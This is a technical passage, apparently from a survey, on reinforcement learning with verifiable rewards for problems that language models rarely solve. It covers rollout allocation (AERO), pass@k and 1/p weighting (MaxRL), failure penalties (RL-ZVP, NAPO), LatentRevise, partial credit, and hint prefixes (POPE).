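### What a first success costs

If rollouts are independent, the average number needed to get one success is 1/p. Luck makes the actual number vary a lot, so a 95% chance of success takes about three times as many:

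| Pass rate | Average rollouts to first success | Rollouts for a 95% chance | Average tokens, at 8,000 per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 800,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 million |

Suppose a training set includes 1,000 problems, each with a pass rate of 0.001. Solving each of them once takes about a million rollouts, or 8 billion tokens. DAPO generates 8,192 rollouts in a round of 512 problems, so a million rollouts would fill about 122 rounds. At a pass rate of 0.01, the rollouts needed would fill about 12.

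A model needs more than one success to learn a problem, but later successes take fewer rollouts. Suppose each success raises the odds of solving the problem by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% then takes 24 successes and roughly 10,000 rollouts. Raising it from 1% to 10% takes about as many successes but only around 1,000 rollouts.

The simplest way to get more attempts is to enlarge every group. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL, the company's long training run, plateaued after thousands of steps. Its gains shrank, and at times the model got worse. BroRL therefore increases the number of rollouts per problem instead of the number of steps. But a uniform increase also gives extra rollouts to problems that don't need them. Giving every problem in a DAPO-sized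 batch 299 rollouts, enough to make a success nearly certain on problems the model solves 1% of the time, would take about 153,000 rollouts per round.

*ReAPO* (2026) argues that more attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes. The 1/p estimate already includes this repetition, since a model that keeps choosing the same wrong approach has a low pass rate. *ReAPO* tries to raise the pass rate by adding the checker's verdict to the prompt after a failed attempt. The model then tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

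### Moving rollouts from easy problems to hard ones

Adaptive allocation starts with a few rollouts for every problem and then spends the rest where they are needed. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called AERO (Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization). It has an average budget of 16 rollouts per problem and works in two stages:

1. Every problem gets eight rollouts. The other eight go into a shared pool.
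2. Problems with no success draw on the pool, two rollouts at a time, until one succeeds or the pool is empty.

AERO then chooses which rollouts to train on. When an extra rollout succeeds, AERO pairs it with one failed rollout. If the model solved a problem less than half the time, AERO keeps the correct rollouts and discards some of the failures. If the model solved it more often, AERO keeps all the rollouts. When a group's rollouts are still all correct or all wrong, AERO uses the adjusted average described earlier to keep their advantages from being zero, and trains on about four of them.

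Pairing the success with a single failure strengthens the update. By Bay and Yearick's formula, one success in a group of 16 produces an update proportional to √15/16, or 0.24. A group of one success and one failure gives 0.5, about twice as large.

However, the pool only moderately expands the search for successes. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs, more than 35% of problems had no success. If 35% of the problems share the whole pool, each gets about 23 more rollouts on average, for a total of 31. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 then has about a 27% chance of producing a success, compared with 15% for a fixed group of 16. At a pass rate of 0.001, the chance rises from 1.6% to 3.1%. AERO can find successes on problems that failed their first eight rollouts by chance, but it will seldom do so on very hard ones.

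AERO mostly improved efficiency. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the same rollout budget as GRPO, AERO used 48% less computation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47% less for the 7-billion one, and it matched or slightly beat GRPO's average accuracy and pass@8. Most of the reduction came from training on fewer rollouts, about 4.6 per problem instead of 16. The share of problems with at least one success rose by 26%. But an average over benchmarks can't show whether the model learned the rescued problems or just trained on the others with less computation.

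### Persisting across many updates

A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 needs more attempts than any reasonable sampling budget allows in a single update, so the search has to continue over many updates. Noukhovitch proposed a method called Never Give Up to remedy the Matthew Effect, in which gains concentrate on easy problems. The method persists with hard problems, and Noukhovitch applies it to mathematics and code.

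Persisting with a hard problem until the model solves it is awkward in asynchronous training, where one set of machines generates rollouts while another updates the policy. This is faster than alternating between the two steps, but it makes rollouts stale, meaning that an older version of the policy produced them. At 16 rollouts per update, the model takes about 63 updates to get its first success on a problem with a pass rate of 0.001, and by then the earliest attempts are about 62 versions old.

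One common solution is to limit how old a rollout can be. In the example in NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO*, the system can use a rollout from version 10 of the policy for the updates at steps 10 and 11 but discards it at step 12. This means attempts at a hard problem can't accumulate for long.

Importance sampling lets a trainer keep older rollouts. It multiplies each token's contribution by π/μ, where π is the current policy's probability for that token and μ is the older policy's probability when it wrote the token. If the policy has become twice as likely to write the token, the token counts double. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this correction's instability to a software problem, in which the programs that generate text and those that train the model often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. After the researchers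 made the probabilities match, training remained stable for 20,000 updates. It worked with rollouts 2 and 8 versions old on mathematics, and with rollouts 64 versions old on tasks that require tools.

Old failures cause little trouble when successes are rare, because the system can compare each new success with a few equally recent failures. The older failures are useful mainly as a count, which shows how hard the problem is. Staleness becomes a serious problem when the system trains on the same success again many updates later.

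An experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys* suggests that returning to hard problems helps a model solve those particular problems. The experiment concentrated on 60 of 353 hard training problems, all of which the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts with a 16,000-token limit. After training, the average success rate on the 60 rose from 10% to 28%, or to 31% with replay, which reuses earlier rollouts. Performance on the other 293 hard problems and a separate test set did not improve. If gains generally don't carry over to other rarely solved problems, a developer has to repeat the search for correct solutions on every problem.

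Searching longer also gives the model more chances to earn a reward with a lucky guess, and a system that stops at the first success can't distinguish a guess from a valid solution. If the answer key is wrong, the system will search for a very long time and then reward a mistake.

### Which problems teach most

The p(1 − p) result favors problems that the model solves about half the time. In *UFO-RL*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues base a similar hypothesis on the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for the range of tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone. A result in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), seems to contradict this. When they trained models on different tenths of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the hardest tenth gave the largest gains.

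They sampled five rollouts per problem from each starting model, ranked the problems by the number of successes, and trained with GRPO on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth near the median or a random tenth. This table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points. In parentheses is the share of training steps in which a group contained both successes and failures:

| Tenth of GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 (14B) |
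|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 (4%) | 8.3 (8%) | 14.9 (7%) |
| Medium | 26.7 (25%) | 24.3 (19%) | 28.5 (23%) |
| Hardest | 34.2 (34%) | 39.4 (30%) | 37.3 (40%) |
| Random | 29.5 (19%) | 34.9 (18%) | 36.2 (22%) |

The shares in parentheses explain most of the contradiction. A problem that a model never solves can't produce a mixed group, yet 30 to 40% of the groups from the hardest tenth were mixed. Many of these problems must therefore have had pass rates well above zero during training. Five rollouts couldn't have shown that a problem's pass rate was near zero, since five straight failures are compatible with a true pass rate as high as 45%. The collection was easy for these models, and its hardest tenth was the part closest to medium difficulty. Qu and colleagues' hard set is hard in a much stricter sense, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed every problem in it in all 128 rollouts.

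A problem's pass rate also changes during training. A problem that starts at 10% passes through the most informative range as the model improves, but the model has almost nothing left to learn from one that starts at 95%. The problems that are most useful over a whole run therefore start at a lower pass rate than those that are most useful for the next update.

The size of the gains also calls for some caution. Qwen3-4B gained 34 points on grade-school problems, so it can't have started above 66%. Yet it solved a third of the 15 much harder AIME problems in the same study when given eight attempts at each. It may have scored low on the easier problems because it had trouble with the answer format or the token limit. If so, the "hardest" problems would partly be those on which it most often failed to finish its answer or format it correctly, and training would quickly fix that.

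Other comparisons in the study are less decisive. For Phi-4, training on a random tenth of the problems worked almost as well as training on the hardest tenth. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which GSM8K was harder, the gain ranged only from 36.5 points with the easiest problems to 40.3 with the hardest. On a second task, keeping track of objects as people swap them, the hardest tenth again gave the best results for all three models in the table, but a tenth was only about a dozen problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B's pass@8 on AIME improved only with training on the hardest problems, rising from 33.3% to 40%, a difference of one problem out of 15.

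The best difficulty probably depends on the model and the goal. *CircuitLens* (2026) selects problems using a score based on the model's internal workings, with low scores marking unfamiliar problems. Training on low-scoring problems improved a 7-billion-parameter model's results by up to 2.9% over random selection when the collection was diverse, but had no detectable effect with a narrow collection of olympiad problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same unfamiliar problems were too hard, and familiar ones were more useful. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that concentrating on hard problems for too long caused forgetting, which also lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's single-attempt accuracy.

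### Comparisons with uniform sampling

Many reported gains from selection methods are only a few points, and two runs of the same method can differ by as much. Liang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B with 13 configurations, using the same 12 random seeds for each and holding everything else fixed. They trained on 15,000 problems in mathematics, logic and science, and tested on 12 benchmarks.

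Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised average accuracy by 7.76 points. Eight methods for selecting or reweighting rollouts, including the 20–80% band, finished within about one point of each other, and none was reliably better or worse than uniform sampling at the 95% confidence level. Three methods that adjusted the mix of subjects during training also failed to beat a fixed equal mix. Llama-3.1-8B was also tested with 12 seeds, and no method stood out on both models.

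The choice of benchmarks mattered more. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once by six benchmarks, mostly mathematics, and once by all 12. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so configurations that ranked high on one tended to rank slightly lower on the other. A developer who tests only mathematics could easily pick a method that does worse than the alternatives on other tasks.

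This is the best evidence that choosing among a model's existing rollouts does little for average scores, but other kinds of filtering might still help. The band filter dropped groups without replacing them, whereas DAPO refills the batch, and a run of 300 steps may end before solved problems take up most of the batch. The methods also selected rollouts only after generating them, so they couldn't reduce the number generated.

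The experiment also didn't test whether it helps to keep sampling hard problems. Every problem got five rollouts at a time, and at a pass rate of 0.01, 95% of such groups contain no success, which leaves nothing for any method to select or reweight. An evaluation of Never Give Up or AERO on hard problems would need to compare methods using the same number of seeds and total rollouts, and report results for each problem instead of an average.

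## Changing the reward or the training objective

A developer can leave the problems unchanged and change what earns a reward or how strongly each rollout affects the update. Most of these methods change how training uses successes the model has already sampled, so they don't help with a problem on which every rollout fails. A few are meant to help the model learn from failed rollouts, and partial credit replaces the all-or-nothing score with a graded one.

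### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. An entropy bonus adds a small multiple of H to the training objective, which discourages the model from settling on one way of writing. The bonus depends only on the model's probabilities, so it needs no successful rollout but carries no information about which alternatives are worth trying.

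Loosening the clipping limit helps only if some rollout succeeds. Clipping often takes effect when a token's probability rises to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it. The limit therefore mostly restrains unlikely tokens, including the ones that made a rare success possible. DAPO raises the upper limit for this reason, but the change benefits only rollouts with a positive advantage.

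Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus (combined with a KL penalty) and a higher clipping limit on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the problems that it had failed in all 128 rollouts. Neither method meaningfully raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight rollouts above what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. With the bonus, entropy shot up early in training and the model never recovered.

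The higher clipping limit also increased entropy. Qu and colleagues attribute this to taking one large step toward a rare success. The step takes probability away from the model's usual tokens but is too crude to make the new solution reliable, so the model becomes less certain. Its next rollouts are more random, and the effect builds up. The results varied a lot with the exact limit, so a better-tuned limit might do less damage.

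Randomness in individual tokens is also an inefficient way to find a new idea. Suppose a solution needs one unusual idea and 200 routine tokens that all have to be right. If extra randomness lowers the model's reliability on each routine token from 99.5% to 98%, the chance of getting all 200 right falls from 37% to under 2%. The idea would have to become about 21 times as likely for the model to solve the problem as often as before.

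### Rewarding pass@k

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. Several methods maximize pass@k instead, so that the model benefits from trying different approaches. The gradient of pass@k on one problem is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

where ∇p is the ordinary gradient. For a single problem, the average update therefore points in the same direction as before. Only its weight relative to other problems changes. With k = 8, the weight is about 7.9 at a pass rate of 0.1%, about 1 at 26% and only 0.06 at 50%.

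Optimizing pass@k can't help when the pass rate p is effectively zero, because ∇p is then effectively zero too, and multiplying it by eight leaves it close to zero. At a pass rate of one in a million, only about one group of eight in 125,000 contains a success. In the others, every selection of k rollouts scores zero, so there are no differences in score to learn from. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works through an extreme version of the method, in which failed rollouts always get zero advantage and a success gets a positive advantage only if it is the only success in its group.

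Qu and colleagues found that as they increased k in pass@k training, the model solved fewer of their hard problems and its average reward fell. This happened even though the model occasionally solved these problems before training and the formula gives such rare successes extra weight. They attribute this to pass@k training sharing credit with failed rollouts, which narrows the gap between failures and successes.

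The way the weight shrinks as a problem improves may also have contributed. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, define a rollout's advantage as the average score of selections that include it minus the average score of selections that leave it out. For a group of eight, this gives each success the following advantage:

| Successes in the group | Ordinary reward (k = 1) | pass@4 |
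|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

A problem therefore produces a large update after its first success and much smaller updates once successes become more common. This fits the lower average reward better than it fits the smaller number of solved problems.

Pass@k objectives may still help keep a model's solutions varied. Takashiro and colleagues' version centers the advantages so that they sum to zero in every group. It improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with an earlier pass@k method. These averages don't show whether the models learned any problems they had almost never solved.

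### Rewarding unlikely solutions

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO tends to neglect the rarer correct solutions to a problem. The researchers used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which writes proofs in Lean, and ranked its correct proofs by how probable they had been before training. Training usually made the common proofs more probable but almost never did so for the rarest. Nothing in GRPO's objective favors common solutions, so the researchers suspect that this bias is a side effect of the optimizer.

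Their remedy is to give common proofs a slightly smaller reward. Within a group of G rollouts, rank 1 is the most probable and rank G the least, and a correct proof earns

r = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

A failed proof still receives a reward of 0. In a group of 32 rollouts, the reward for a correct proof ranges from about 0.76 if it is the most probable rollout to 1 if it is the least probable.

This method addresses a different kind of rarity from rare success on a hard problem. If a group contains only one success, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO cancels the size of the reward, so the advantages are the same as without the change. The method therefore makes a direct difference only when a group contains at least two successes.

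He and colleagues counted how many of 9,600 theorems each version proved at least once in 32 attempts during a single pass through the training set. The untrained model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and GRPO with the new reward 8,023. Lean checks every proof, so none of these successes are lucky guesses. Updating twice on each batch raised the total to 8,065, but updating twice without the new reward gave 8,008. The revised versions also used a stronger KL penalty, although the researchers report that this alone did not help much. Much of the improvement therefore did not require rewarding unlikely proofs.

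### Weighting problems by 1/p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to whole problems on which success is rare. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / mean

With one success in a group of eight, MaxRL gives the success an advantage of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. With unlimited rollouts, MaxRL multiplies a problem's ordinary gradient by 1/p, where p is the problem's pass rate. This is equivalent to maximizing the average of log p instead of p, so raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising one from 10% to 100%.

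In the two-outcome model, the weight 1/p cancels one of the two factors that make learning slow:

- The logit now moves at the rate dz/dt = (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p.
- The pass rate therefore improves at the speed dp/dt = p(1 − p)².
- The time needed to reach 50% from a starting pass rate p₀ is T = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) + 2 − 1/(1 − p₀).

For small p₀, this is about ln(1/p₀) + 1. Making a problem ten times harder therefore adds only about 2.3 units of time.

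But this assumes that every update includes some successes. With groups of G rollouts, the average weight is (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p, which can't exceed G − 1 however small p becomes. Putting this into the toy model gives the last two columns:

| Starting pass rate | Plain policy gradient | 1/p weight, unlimited rollouts | MaxRL, groups of 64 | MaxRL, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
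| 0.01 | 108 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 8 | 22 | 149 |

At a starting pass rate of 0.001, moving from groups of eight to groups of 64 cuts the number of updates almost sevenfold, but each update takes eight times as many rollouts, so the total number of rollouts stays about the same. MaxRL makes much better use of each success, but the model still has to find the successes by sampling. MaxRL also gives a lucky guess the same large weight as any other success.

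The weighting worked well in experiments where the model succeeded only occasionally. In one, a model with about 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes, and MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze beat GRPO with 128. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts each. Throughout training, the MaxRL models solved more of the problems at least once than the GRPO models did. They also had higher pass@k than both the base and GRPO models in seven of eight benchmark comparisons.

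Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested the same 1/p weight in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that how much it helps depends on the starting model. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 2.5% of a set of arithmetic puzzles. Training raised this to about 80% with the 1/p weight and 74% with GRPO. The two methods performed equally well until around step 150 to 200, after which only the 1/p version kept improving. The researchers think it was still learning from the remaining hard puzzles. A version that gave every problem the same effective weight did no better than GRPO.

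The weighting made no meaningful difference for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already solved 30 to 40% of their training problems. This would be expected if most of those problems had moderate pass rates, but an average could also obscure gains on the hardest ones.

Heckel and colleagues give every failure an advantage of −1, even when every attempt in a group fails, whereas MaxRL skips such groups because its developers found that skipping them worked better.

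### Penalizing failures

In principle, a model can learn from failures by elimination, because making every possible failure less likely makes the solutions more likely on average. But if p is the pass rate, the average gradient over failures is only p/(1 − p) times as large as the average gradient over successes. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that is about a thousandth. A handful of sampled failures gives a very noisy estimate of such a small quantity, so nearly all of the update comes from accidental features of those rollouts.

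Some methods therefore try to penalize failures selectively. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, present RL-ZVP, which uses the entropy at each token. In a zero-success group, token t gets the advantage

A_t = −α × (H_max − H_t)

where H_t is the entropy at that token, H_max is the highest entropy in the rollout, and α is a small constant. Tokens that the model was sure of get the largest penalty. Tokens at points of real uncertainty, where the model might have chosen another approach, get little or none. RL-ZVP also rewards groups in which every rollout succeeds, so its overall results combine two changes.

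Compared with GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.2 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. Le and colleagues separated the two changes for the smaller model, using three of the benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| Penalties for zero-success groups only | 47.3% |
| Rewards for all-correct groups only | 47.8% |
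| Both, with the same size of advantage for every token | 46.9% |
| Both, scaled by entropy (RL-ZVP) | 49.9% |

Penalizing failures alone added only about half a point. The full method also needed careful tuning. With α at 0.1 it reached 49.9%, but at 0.05 it did no better than GRPO and at 0.3 it did worse. Most of the gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are more encouraging. That model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch at the start, and GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply early on while RL-ZVP's rose steadily. But Le and colleagues don't report how pass rates changed on individual hard problems.

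NAPO, the method in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026), penalizes whole rollouts by different amounts. It measures how uncertain the model was in the first 20% of a rollout compared with the rollout as a whole. In a zero-success group, the rollout with the most early uncertainty by this measure gets an advantage of −1, the one with the least gets 0, and the others fall in between. The rationale is that an uncertain opening is easier to redirect. RL-ZVP has almost the opposite rationale, because it protects uncertain tokens from penalties, though it compares tokens within a rollout rather than whole rollouts.

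The researchers chose this measure because failures with uncertain openings were more common on problems that the model soon solved for the first time. However, some of those first successes were probably due to resampling. In two short continuations of the same training run, 120 and about 118 training problems went from unsolved to solved on average, but 116 and about 103 went from solved to unsolved. An uncertain opening may only indicate that a problem's pass rate was already a little above zero.

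NAPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 from 70% with GRPO to 80% on AIME 2024 (three more problems), and from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 (two more problems). On Math-Beyond, a harder benchmark, NAPO reached 35.9%, above GRPO's 33.7% but below the untrained model's 39.8%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed, with a decline on AIME 2025.

NAPO outperformed uniform penalties by more than it outperformed GRPO. Its pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 17.5 points higher than when every failure in a zero-success group received an advantage of −0.1, and 30 points higher than when each received −1. Uniform penalties therefore appear to have been worse than ignoring these failures, as GRPO does. Each method was trained only once in this comparison, but the large gaps fit the argument that indiscriminate penalties mostly add noise.

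### Turning a failed rollout into a success

RLVR already has the correct final answer to each problem, even when it has no worked solution. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, use that answer to repair a failed rollout. The repair works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model:

1. Take a failed rollout and separate the first 80% of its reasoning from the rest.
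2. Keep the model fixed and adjust the embeddings of that first part in up to ten small steps. The adjustment makes the correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely, while keeping the text plausible.
3. Keep each adjusted embedding within the range of mixtures of real token embeddings, so that the method can't hide the answer in arbitrary numbers.
4. Have the model write a new ending from the adjusted beginning, and check its final answer.
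5. If the answer is right, convert the beginning back into ordinary tokens and add the repaired rollout to the group before computing advantages.

LatentRevise therefore needs no sampled success, because it manufactures one. GRPO then has a positive example to compare with the failures.

Guo and colleagues trained two models only on problems that each had failed in all 32 rollouts. There were 6,580 such problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 3,642 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

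| Training method | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| GRPO with LatentRevise, 8 rollouts | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

LatentRevise scored highest in every column, but doubling the number of rollouts gave much of the same improvement in pass@1. The scores also come from problems other than the hard training problems, so they don't show how many of those the models learned to solve.

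The repaired rollouts may not be valid solutions. The method pushes the reasoning toward a known answer, then checks only whether the model gives that answer. This could easily produce the unsupported jumps that Mang and colleagues call miracle steps. The model also writes the new ending from the adjusted embeddings, so the ending may not follow from the ordinary tokens that replace them. Guo and colleagues report that the new endings are longer and include more self-correction, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound.

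### Partial credit and sudden success

With partial credit, the model can learn from a group in which no rollout fully succeeds, as long as some rollouts earn more credit than others. Programming suits this because a program can pass some of its tests and fail the rest. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested the idea on puzzles from Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

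Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. The researchers then trained it on 742 of them in three ways:

- With a reward only for passing every test, the model learned nothing.
- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
- With the partial reward first and the full-pass reward afterwards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. It then rose suddenly, and the trained model went on to solve all the test puzzles.

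Partial credit probably levelled off because a program can earn most of the reward without the right method. A program that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct. One that looks for only part of the pattern passes even more tests, but neither program is necessarily close to a full solution.

GRPO makes this worse by reinforcing anything that scores above the group's average. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, seven pass 90% and eight pass 70%. The perfect program gets an advantage of about +1.8, and each of the seven near misses gets about +0.9, so their combined advantage is more than three times that of the perfect program. With the full-pass reward, the perfect program gets +3.9 and all the others get −0.3. Partial credit helps the model reach its first full successes, but after that it shifts much of the training signal to near misses.

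Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term that usually describes a network that memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes. The rise could have a simpler explanation. In the two-outcome model, when a problem's pass rate climbs from 0.1% to 50%, about 89% of that time passes before it reaches 1%, so a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is normal. All the puzzles also share one method, so each success helps with the rest. With 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle, 450 steps produce about 346,000 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 full successes.

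The same research found a similar jump without partial credit. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve a few basic problems that required writing a program to simulate bouncing balls. When it was rewarded only for a full pass, it made little progress until about step 200, when its success rate jumped to around 70%. Partial credit therefore seems to have mattered in the factory puzzles because it produced the first successes, which ordinary reinforcement learning could then learn from.

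Attempts to shorten the flat stretch had drawbacks. Adding earlier successful programs to new groups made the rise start sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the rise start sooner, but it made training less stable.

Partial credit did not work on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Partial credit helps only if the improvements it rewards lead toward a full solution.

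Many tasks have no such score. In mathematics, a final answer that is numerically close to the correct one is little evidence of sound reasoning, because an answer of 41 when the correct answer is 40 could come from one slip at the end or from a completely mistaken approach. Sun and colleagues note that grading the intermediate steps of mathematical solutions is expensive and hard to do at scale. The benefit that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved for step-by-step rewards also depends on perfect grading, which a language model grader could not guarantee.

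## Giving hints and partial solutions during training

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may succeed if the prompt also contains the first lines of a solution or the name of a theorem to use. Several training methods add such hints to produce the first success that GRPO needs, and reward the model for reaching the right answer. The methods differ in what the hint contains, when the model gets it and how they withdraw it. They all face the difficulty that the model practices with hints but is later tested without them.

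### What a prefix does to a group of rollouts

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a prefix (the opening part of a correct solution) raises its pass rate to 30%. With groups of eight rollouts, the difference looks like this:

| | Problem alone | Problem with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Average successes per group | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| Chance that all eight fail | 99.2% | 5.8% |
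| Average number of groups until one contains a success | 125 | 1.06 |

The most common result with the prefix is two successes and six failures. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the problem contributes to the update almost every time it is sampled.

But this update makes the successful text more probable after the problem *and the prefix*. To see what that does for the problem alone, suppose an unaided rollout can succeed only by first getting as far as the end of the prefix. Let r be the chance that it gets there and s the chance that it succeeds from there:

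p = r × s

Here s is 0.3, so r is about 1 in 300. If practice with the prefix raises s to 0.9 but r stays the same, the unaided pass rate only triples, to 0.3%, and 97.6% of unaided groups still contain no success. If r also rises tenfold, the pass rate reaches 3% and about one group in five contains a success. So when the prefix contains an idea the model lacks, the model has to become more likely to find that idea without help, as well as better at continuing from it.

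### How POPE chooses and mixes its hints

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, is the method that Qu and colleagues built for the hard problems described earlier. "Privileged" refers to information that is available only in training, in this case solutions written by people. The method has four steps:

1. Cut prefixes of several evenly spaced lengths from the solution to each hard problem.
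2. Sample the base model with each prefix and keep the shortest one that produces a success. If none does, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put the problem and its prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. Run GRPO on an equal mix of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems.

The prefix is part of the prompt, so training never rewards the model for writing it. The current policy generates everything after the prefix, which keeps the method on-policy. A shorter prefix leaves more of the solution for the model to work out, and an unaided rollout is more likely to reach the point where the prefix ends.

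The unhinted half of the mix matters because it rewards the model for solving the whole problem without help. The hinted versions mainly raise s, as defined above. Once the higher s leads to a few unaided successes, the unhinted versions can raise r as well.

### Why practice with a prefix might carry over

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call stitching. The prefix takes the model to a state from which it can sometimes succeed, and training makes success from there more reliable. An unaided rollout then only has to reach that state, or a similar one, because the model has already learned to continue from there.

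Reaching it could still be very unlikely. But reasoning models check their work, restate earlier steps and start again, so a hinted rollout may go back over the idea in the prefix or restart the problem from the beginning. The model then earns rewards from states close to the original problem, including some it could plausibly reach unaided.

To test this, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction to tell the model to use the prefix silently and begin with the next step, without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to anything in the prefix. If the model transfers the skill by revisiting the prefix, this change should weaken the transfer. The model trained with the new instruction did better on the hinted problems than the model trained with the original, but its pass@32 on the unhinted problems was lower. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the model trained with the original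 instruction used several ideas from the prefix in its unaided solution, while the other model took a different approach.

The experiment supports the stitching account and also shows that success with hints is a poor measure of progress, since the two scores moved in opposite directions. It doesn't establish the mechanism, because the new instruction also made the hinted prompt less like the plain one, which could have reduced transfer in other ways.

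### POPE's results

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their set of 256 hard problems. They compared POPE with GRPO and with two ways of training on the solutions directly. All scores are percentages, for problems without hints:

| Training | Hard set, pass rate | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass rate | HMMT 2025, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
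| GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Imitating the prefix and a successful continuation by the model | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

GRPO without hints produced most of the improvement in pass rate on the hard set, and POPE added only 2 points. POPE's lead was larger in pass@16, at almost 10 points, or about 25 more problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. This is what one would expect if the hints led to first successes on problems where GRPO had found none, though the model was still far from solving those problems reliably.

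POPE also beat GRPO on HMMT by almost 7 points, though adding 256 easy problems had produced nearly the same gain without hints. Hints and easy problems work well together. Adding about 1,000 easy problems without hints had cut the pass rate on the hard set to 2.2%, but with the same mix POPE kept it at 14.0% and raised HMMT pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%.

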